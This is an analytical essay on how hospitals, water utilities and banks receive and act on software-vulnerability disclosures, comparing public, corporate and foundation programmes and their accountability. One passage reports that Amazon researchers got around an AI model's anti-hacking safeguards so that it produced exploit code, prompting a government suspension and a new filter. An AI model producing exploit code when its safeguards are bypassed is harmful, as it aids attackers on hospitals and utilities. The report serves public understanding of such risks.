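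Unlike banks, hospitals also have to wait for medical device makers to test and release fixes. The maker of an infusion pump or scanner tests the software as part of the whole device, and a regulator clears the device on that basis. A hospital that changed the software itself could make the device unsafe and would probably lose the maker's support.

This wait comes mostly from the maker's testing and the hospital's schedule, since a hospital with one CT scanner has to cancel appointments to update it. The US Food and Drug Administration does not usually need to review a change made only to improve security, although people often blame regulators for the delay. A US law passed in late 2022 requires the makers of new connected devices to have a plan for handling vulnerabilities, but hospitals still use many devices that are older than the law.

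Hospitals came late to the restricted AI programmes. In May, health system leaders were still hoping to join Glasswing, according to Becker's Hospital Review. HaystackID's *Glasswing widens* reports that some hospitals gained access in the June expansion. A hospital with access can use the AI model to check its own network and the software it has written. But if it finds a flaw in a pump, only the manufacturer can repair it, so giving access to device makers may protect more patients.

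### One flaw at a bank and a water utility

Suppose a large bank's AI model finds a flaw that lets an attacker take control of a machine over a network. The flaw is in an open-source library that the bank uses in its customer website. A manufacturer has also built the library into the pump controllers of a water utility serving 20,000 people. The bank belongs to Athena, so it gets a repaired library 30 days before disclosure.

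| | Large bank | Small water utility |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Its own model finds the flaw, and the hub supplies a repaired library before publication | After publication, from the controller's maker, a contractor, WaterISAC or CISA |
| Finding affected machines | Staff search a list of the components in each system | The manager has to ask the maker |
| Same day | Staff filter hostile traffic, look for intruders and start testing the repaired library | Staff disconnect the controllers from the internet and operate remote pumps by hand |
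| Installing the fix | Staff update a few servers, check them and then update the rest | A contractor loads the maker's update at the next planned shutdown |
| No patch available | The bank pays for a backport, isolates the system or replaces it | The utility keeps the controllers isolated and saves for new ones |

The utility could easily miss the warning even if it reads every alert. The public advisory names the library, which the manager has probably never heard of. The controller's maker must first work out which of its products contain the library. Some buyers ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, but a controller bought fifteen years ago probably did not come with one.

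Once the manager knows, the first step is to unplug the controllers' internet connection or block it at the firewall, which is quick. The pumps keep running, because a controller normally works without the internet. But the staff can no longer see tank levels from the office, so somebody has to drive to each site, and the contractor who used to fix problems remotely has to come in person. A small team can keep this up for a weekend, but probably not for months.

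If the maker says a fix is six months away, the utility needs a workable way to operate until then. It could restore remote access through a separate, protected gateway that requires a second proof of identity and admits only the contractor's computer. It could also set up a one-way link that lets office staff see tank levels but prevents anyone from sending commands from there. Float switches and other mechanical limits can stop a tank from overflowing even if an intruder sends the controller false instructions. If the maker never produces a fix, these measures have to last until the utility can afford a new controller.

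The bank has more choices than the utility because it controls its own software, but switching a system off would disrupt its business more, since customers expect the website to work at all hours. The bank therefore depends more on a patch, while the utility can get much of the protection it needs by isolating its systems, if somebody warns it in time.

A coordinator could help the utility most by telling the controller's maker about the flaw during the 30-day embargo. The maker could then publish a list of affected models, with instructions for isolating them, on the same day as the advisory. This would add another company that might leak the flaw, but the maker has to learn of it anyway to repair its products, and telling it a month later would leave the utility exposed for longer.

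### Help for small operators

In section 2(c)(iii) of his June order, Trump directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and, in some cases, powerful AI models. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, does not entitle any bank to a model, although American Banker's headline said it gives small banks access to them. The order's search for grant money also offers operators little, because it concerns funds for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", whereas a small utility more often needs to pay someone to install fixes. CISA does not seem to have published how many small operators have received a model or any other tool because of the order.

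The most concrete federal effort is Project Watershed 250, which the White House started in Texas on 31 August. Companies including Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Dragos provide free services to water utilities, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The services include assessments, simulated attacks and, most usefully, hands-on help with repairs. Texas Cyber Command oversees the work.

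Reports differ on the pilot's length. Axios and CyberScoop gave six months, which would end around the end of February 2027, while Cybersecurity Dive gave 60 days, which would have ended in October. There appear to be no published results or count of participating utilities. The White House nevertheless plans to expand the project nationwide. In October it announced a similar scheme for hospitals in South Carolina, Project Lifeline 250, according to *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

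States have also started to act. On 10 August Governor Gavin Newsom announced California's AI Cyber Defense Program, which is supposed to help state systems and critical infrastructure find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. There seems to be no public account of which operators it has helped. Other states may struggle to copy it. State technology and security chiefs need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and health care, according to a report covered in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026). Many states say they cannot afford their existing work, yet the White House is relying on states to run its pilots.

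Industry bodies and volunteers fill some of the gaps. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electricity utilities, started a programme to help its members assess and improve the security of their office and industrial systems, according to S&P Global. DEF CON Franklin, a project that came out of the DEF CON hacker conference, plans to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. Geller (2026) reported in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* that the project was still looking for grants in August, and that its founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in.

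| Scheme | Delivered | Promised or not yet known |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2(c)(iii) of the June order | An instruction to CISA | Tools and models for small operators |
| Project Watershed 250 | A pilot in Texas with more than ten companies | Results and a national expansion |
| Project Lifeline 250 | An announcement | Free help for South Carolina hospitals |
| California's programme | An announcement | Help for state systems and infrastructure |
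| EPA assistance | Work with 277 water systems in 2025, and free assessments | Help for most of the remaining systems |
| Anthropic's programmes | Access for some power, water and health organisations | How many small operators have benefited |
| OpenAI's Frontline Defenders | An open application process | Most of the $1 billion |
| DEF CON Franklin's payments | A plan | The money |

Earlier schemes suggest that many organizations will not take up free help. In June 2024 the Biden White House announced free and low-cost security services from technology companies for small and rural hospitals. By September about 350 of some 1,800 hospitals, or 19%, were using them, according to Nextgov's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House’s free cyber* (2024). Microsoft's part of the effort included 550 hospitals by March 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025).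 That is progress, but a hospital that has signed up may not have fixed anything.

Similarly, many more water utilities expressed interest in a pilot than finished its training. In the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, the organisers' first recommendation was to recognize that "free" is not enough, and they also recommended hands-on technical help. This is a good reason to expect more from Watershed's repair work than from AI credits.

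The EPA announced more than $9 million in security grants for midsize and large water systems. Large systems serve more people, so this may protect the most people per dollar, but a village utility cannot use the money to hire anyone. Several villages could share one engineer, who would list each utility's controllers on site, take them off the open internet and be the person to call when WaterISAC sends an alert. This would cost far less than giving every utility its own security team, and the engineer could also tell a clearinghouse which old controllers are still in use.

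## Who answers for the decisions

A rural hospital depends on other people's decisions about software flaws, such as which reports to check first, whom to warn early and when to publish. Those people are accountable if they have to explain their decisions to someone who can act when a decision is bad. Five questions help compare a public clearinghouse, an AI company's programme and a membership foundation.

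| | Gold Eagle | Anthropic's programmes | Akrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rules public? | The order is, but the criteria for setting priorities are not | The disclosure policy is, but the vetting criteria for the top tier are not | The main steps are, but there seems to be no public charter |
| Does anyone report results? | No | Yes for open-source code, but only survey totals for partners | Only rough estimates |
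| Can outsiders check them? | Congress and government auditors can, but the public can't | Partly, through the ledger | Not yet |
| Can someone harmed complain? | Yes, to Congress or an inspector general, but the order gives no right to sue | A maintainer can ask for more time, but a hospital has no set procedure | There seems to be no published procedure |
| Can anyone replace the people in charge? | The president can, and voters can replace the president | The company's board can | Probably the members' representatives |

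Gold Eagle has published the least but has the strongest overseers. The order in the Federal Register does not require Treasury to report to the public or Congress on the clearinghouse, or to let anyone review it. Congress can still summon officials and change their budgets, and inspectors general can read internal files. Whether they use these powers depends largely on politics. Starks expected Democrats to examine the cuts at CISA aggressively once they control Congress.

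The president can replace Gold Eagle's leaders at any time, even for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented Gold Eagle to reporters in July, is leaving the government. He lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to Geller's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (2026).

Anthropic has published enough figures for critics to use against it, as VulnCheck did when it audited the company's ledger. But Anthropic writes its own disclosure policy, can change it, and decides which totals to release. Unlike an unhappy customer, a hospital that has never bought anything from Anthropic can't move to a competitor, even if Anthropic knows of a flaw in the hospital's software.

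Other Linux Foundation funds suggest how members might control Akrites. Under OpenSSF's *Participation Agreement*, the governing board can amend the charter with the Linux Foundation's approval, and only companies that belong to the Linux Foundation can join. At the eBPF Foundation, which supports a technology used inside the Linux kernel, each Platinum member appoints a board representative, while Silver members elect one representative for every five Silver members, up to three. Under these rules, a fund with ten Platinum and 100 Silver members would have ten Platinum representatives and three Silver ones. If Akrites works similarly, its leaders would answer mainly to the companies that pay the most.

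### A flaw that waits 120 days

Suppose a finder reports a serious flaw in an open-source library on 1 March 2027, and the maintainers hear about it the same day. A hospital group's patient records system contains the library. By 29 June, 120 days later, the flaw still has no fix. Criminals exploit it to lock the group's computers, and its hospitals cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere.

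| Who handled the report | Who knew, besides the finder and maintainers | Who has to explain the delay | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Clearinghouse and CISA staff | Treasury and CISA officials | The president, and Congress or an inspector general if they ask |
| Anthropic, as the finder | Any outside firm that checked the finding | Anthropic's managers | The company's board; they can choose whether to explain it publicly |
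| Akrites | The response team, including engineers lent by members | The team's leaders | Probably a board that represents the members |

If the maintainers had not replied or had refused a reasonable timetable, CISA could have disclosed the flaw from 15 April, 45 days after first contacting them. Officials would have to explain why they waited another 75 days and whether they could have warned hospitals privately. The hospital group might request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency would have to withhold it if the finder had sent it under the 2015 sharing law. This exemption encourages companies to report flaws, but it would also make it harder for a victim to learn what officials knew.

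If Anthropic found the flaw, its new policy would have set a publication deadline of 31 March, unless it granted an extension. Missing that deadline by 90 days would be easy to criticize, and the ledger would eventually show when Anthropic says it told the maintainers. But if Anthropic had published on time, it would have to defend giving criminals three months to exploit a flaw that had no fix. The hospital group would have had the same three months to isolate the system, if it knew the system contained the library.

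Akrites follows each project's embargo policy and could reply that the maintainers had not accepted its patch. The maintainers may be volunteers, and open-source licences normally disclaim liability, so the hospital group probably couldn't recover anything from them either.

The hospital group has the clearest duty to explain itself, although it learned of the flaw last. If the attackers reached patients' records, US health privacy rules generally require the group to tell those patients and the federal health department within 60 days.

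None of this shows who was at fault. The maintainers may have needed four months to write a safe fix, or the supplier of the records system may have ignored a warning. Finding out would require evidence from all of them, and until January 2025 the United States had a body that could try to collect it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. It brought together senior officials and industry executives to study major incidents, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its first inquiry, in 2022, concerned Log4Shell, the flaw in the Java library Log4j that an engineer at Alibaba Cloud had reported. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructed who knew about the flaw and when:

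- 24 November 2021: the engineer emailed the Apache Software Foundation a description of the flaw and a demonstration of an attack.
- 29 November: Apache's developers began reviewing a fix in public.
- 1 December: a technology company recorded the first known use of the flaw, which looked like somebody testing the engineer's demonstration.
- 9 December: a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat, and people reported attacks on Twitter.
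- 10 December: Apache released the fix earlier than planned.
- 13 December: Alibaba told the Chinese industry ministry, according to the Chinese government.

The board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals and made 19 recommendations. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. One US cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The board recommended testing paid maintenance for critical open-source software four years before companies set up the repair hubs.

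An inquiry like this could tell the hospital group what happened during the 120 days, but it would bring no compensation. The board did not assign blame or punish anyone, which probably encouraged companies to talk to it.

Some of those the Cyber Safety Review Board questioned about Log4j refused to answer. A Chinese security company didn't reply, and the Chinese government did not say whether it had punished Alibaba. Reviewing its own work, the board (2022) called Log4j an "easy" case, because few of the organisations involved were under investigation. It warned that a company at the centre of an attack might keep quiet, and asked Congress for a limited power to demand evidence. It also wanted permanent staff and a reliable budget, since members had been filling gaps in their own time. The inquiry took nearly 136 days, although the president had allowed 90. The Department of Homeland Security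 (2023) published a draft bill to give the board a basis in law, but Congress didn't pass it.

Without that basis, the government could end the board's work in a day. On 20 January 2025 the acting Homeland Security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine US telecoms companies. Katie Moussouris, a former member, thought any new members would probably have to start again, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Interview notes would survive, but in her experience people needed to have been present to write the report.

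Later that year, four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board. An official had already promised to do so "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive, but it does not seem to have happened. The old board had weaknesses, including members who worked for companies it might investigate and had to step aside when it did. Dmitri Alperovitch, another former member, wanted an independent body with full-time members.

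Congress now has at least two proposals for a replacement. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). To investigate the 120-day case properly, a new board would need the power to demand records from Treasury and CISA as well as from companies. Its members would also need fixed terms, or a president could dismiss them when an inquiry became embarrassing.

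### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

The dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how much power the government has over a private programme. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both are built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

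Officials were worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. In its defence, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same flaws in its tests, and that every model it tried, including a Chinese one, could produce the same demonstration.

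In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave another reason, saying that Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously and that officials no longer trusted it. Sources told the broadcaster that the government had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test of the president's new order on AI. A person close to the company replied that officials had demanded, without giving details, that it withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. The government does not seem to have published the evidence needed to settle it.

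#### The effect on defenders

The National Security Agency was among the users that lost Mythos 5, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). More than 100 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the directive. They argued that the disputed technique amounted to reviewing code for flaws, which defenders need to do, and that Chinese models were only months behind. SC Media also quoted critics of the letter, including Zack Korman of the security company Embroidery, who pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

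Defenders probably lost little in those weeks, because Mythos 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. About 100 organisations regained access on 26 June, and everyone else could use the models again from 1 July. But a bank that had built its scanning around one model now knew it could lose that model in an evening.

#### The reversal

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

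In its announcement that day, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and take part in the new clearinghouse. It may have wanted to do all this anyway, since it had worked with the government for years. But its best products had just been taken offline, so it was not in a strong position to refuse a voluntary programme.

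Trump's order barred the government from using the order's section on AI models to require a licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, the government stopped two models using export controls, a separate power that the order did not limit. The voluntary framework therefore protects AI companies less than it appears to.

Courts may not protect them much either, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. A judge did block parts of the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the government appealed.

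Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Axios reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected customers at the government's request, but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

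Officials have a reasonable case for acting before they can explain everything. If a model helps criminals attack hospitals, a month of consultation is too long, and publishing the evidence could teach others the technique. A law could allow an immediate suspension but require officials to give the company detailed written reasons within a few days. The suspension would end after two weeks unless an independent panel agreed to extend it. Under the present arrangement, officials did change course, but they did not have to show anyone outside government why they had acted.

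### Decentralised disclosure or public leadership

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, opposes the federal clearinghouse. It wants finders, vendors and operators to keep dealing with one another directly, under widely accepted norms and standards for responsible disclosure. It argues that operators already have a strong interest in protecting their own networks and know best whether a patch will break something. It therefore wants AI companies to give operators broad access to capable models, without the government choosing who gets it.

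The group's main evidence is falling participation in the government's automated system for exchanging signs of attacks. By 2024, one private platform supplied 89% of the system's public collection. The group also considers fears about antitrust law unfounded, because US enforcement agencies have accepted legitimate sharing of security information for more than two decades.

This is good evidence that companies will ignore a government service they don't find useful. It is weaker evidence against Gold Eagle, because an automated feed of suspicious internet addresses is very different from a case manager who persuades a vendor to fix a flaw. The exemption in the 2015 law also protects companies from antitrust lawsuits brought by competitors, which the enforcement agencies' policy does not.

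Self-interest has limits too, because a bank has a strong reason to repair its own copy of a software library but much less reason to tell the water utility that uses the same one. The Internet Governance Project cites Glasswing as proof that decentralised defence works. Glasswing's partners did repair their own products quickly, but maintainers have patched only a small share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. Glasswing is also an odd example of decentralisation, since one company chooses its members. The project accepts part of this criticism and concedes that Glasswing's "club governance" has to change.

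Supporters of public leadership point first to the shortage of people to write and install fixes. FDD expects more flaws than federal agencies can patch quickly, so somebody has to set priorities across the whole government. There is also a democratic argument that, when engineers can fix only a bank's software or a hospital's this week, a public official can at least weigh the claims of account holders and patients without belonging to either industry.

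That argument would be stronger if Gold Eagle published how it makes such choices. Treasury has its own ties to the banks, and the June directive shows how abruptly political priorities can change. FDD also attaches conditions to its support, including more skilled staff and strict controls on who can see the collected flaws.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about ordinary vulnerability reports, because finders can already report directly to maintainers and Gold Eagle can't stop them. They disagree more sharply about access to the models. The Internet Governance Project sees the government's 30 days of early access and its part in choosing users as an unnecessary barrier that slows defenders down. The June directive supports that concern, but without the government, access would still be restricted, and Anthropic or OpenAI alone would decide who gets it.

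### When one company sells both the finding and the fixing

In August, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and calling for a global surge in defence. The warning may well be right, and the rise in attacks that Google has recorded supports it. But OpenAI also sells Daybreak, which finds flaws and helps repair them, and it earns more if people believe the warning, so they should look for evidence from sources that don't profit from it.

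A company that sells both services benefits when its findings look numerous and severe. If it sells repaired copies, it also has a reason not to hurry a free fix. Chainguard is in this position, because the head start that Athena's members get would be worth less if a maintainer released a free fix on the first day. There seems to be no public evidence that Chainguard has held back a report for this reason, and its reputation would suffer badly if it did.

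Forbidding a company from both finding flaws and selling repairs would do more harm than good. Whoever has just found and reproduced a flaw is often the best person to draft the fix, and maintainers have asked for patches with their reports. A better safeguard would be for the company to publish three dates for each closed case: when it confirmed the flaw, when it told the maintainers and when paying customers received a repaired copy. Anyone could then see whether customers regularly got repairs weeks before the maintainers heard about the flaws.

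Severity ratings also need some independence from sales interests. Anthropic uses outside firms to check its findings, but it chooses and presumably pays them, so they have a reason to favor it. A maintainer's rating is a useful check, although maintainers may want their own code to look safe.

Moving the work to a foundation does not remove the conflict. Most of the 19 founding members that the Linux Foundation listed for Akrites sell security products, AI models or both. Eli Schwartz, a developer with the Linux distribution Gentoo, had heard that members could pay their dues in AI computing credits, according to a message that Perez (2026) quoted on a security mailing list. Schwartz blamed the Linux Foundation's corporate backers for putting users at risk. David Wheeler, an open-source security specialist, told critics to read the announcement, which promises that fixes will go back to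 each original project (Wheeler, 2026). That promise addresses the fear that members would keep fixes for themselves, but not the influence of members who also sell repairs. Rival members can at least watch one another. RapidFort, for example, has reason to object if Chainguard gets favourable treatment.

Public bodies have commercial conflicts of interest too. Nextgov reported in November that Trump had nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of Palantir, a major government software contractor, to lead CISA. Senior US officials must disclose their investments, and it is a crime for them to work on matters in which they have a financial interest unless they get a waiver. Akrites does not seem to have published a comparable rule for engineers who rank flaws in their own employer's products.
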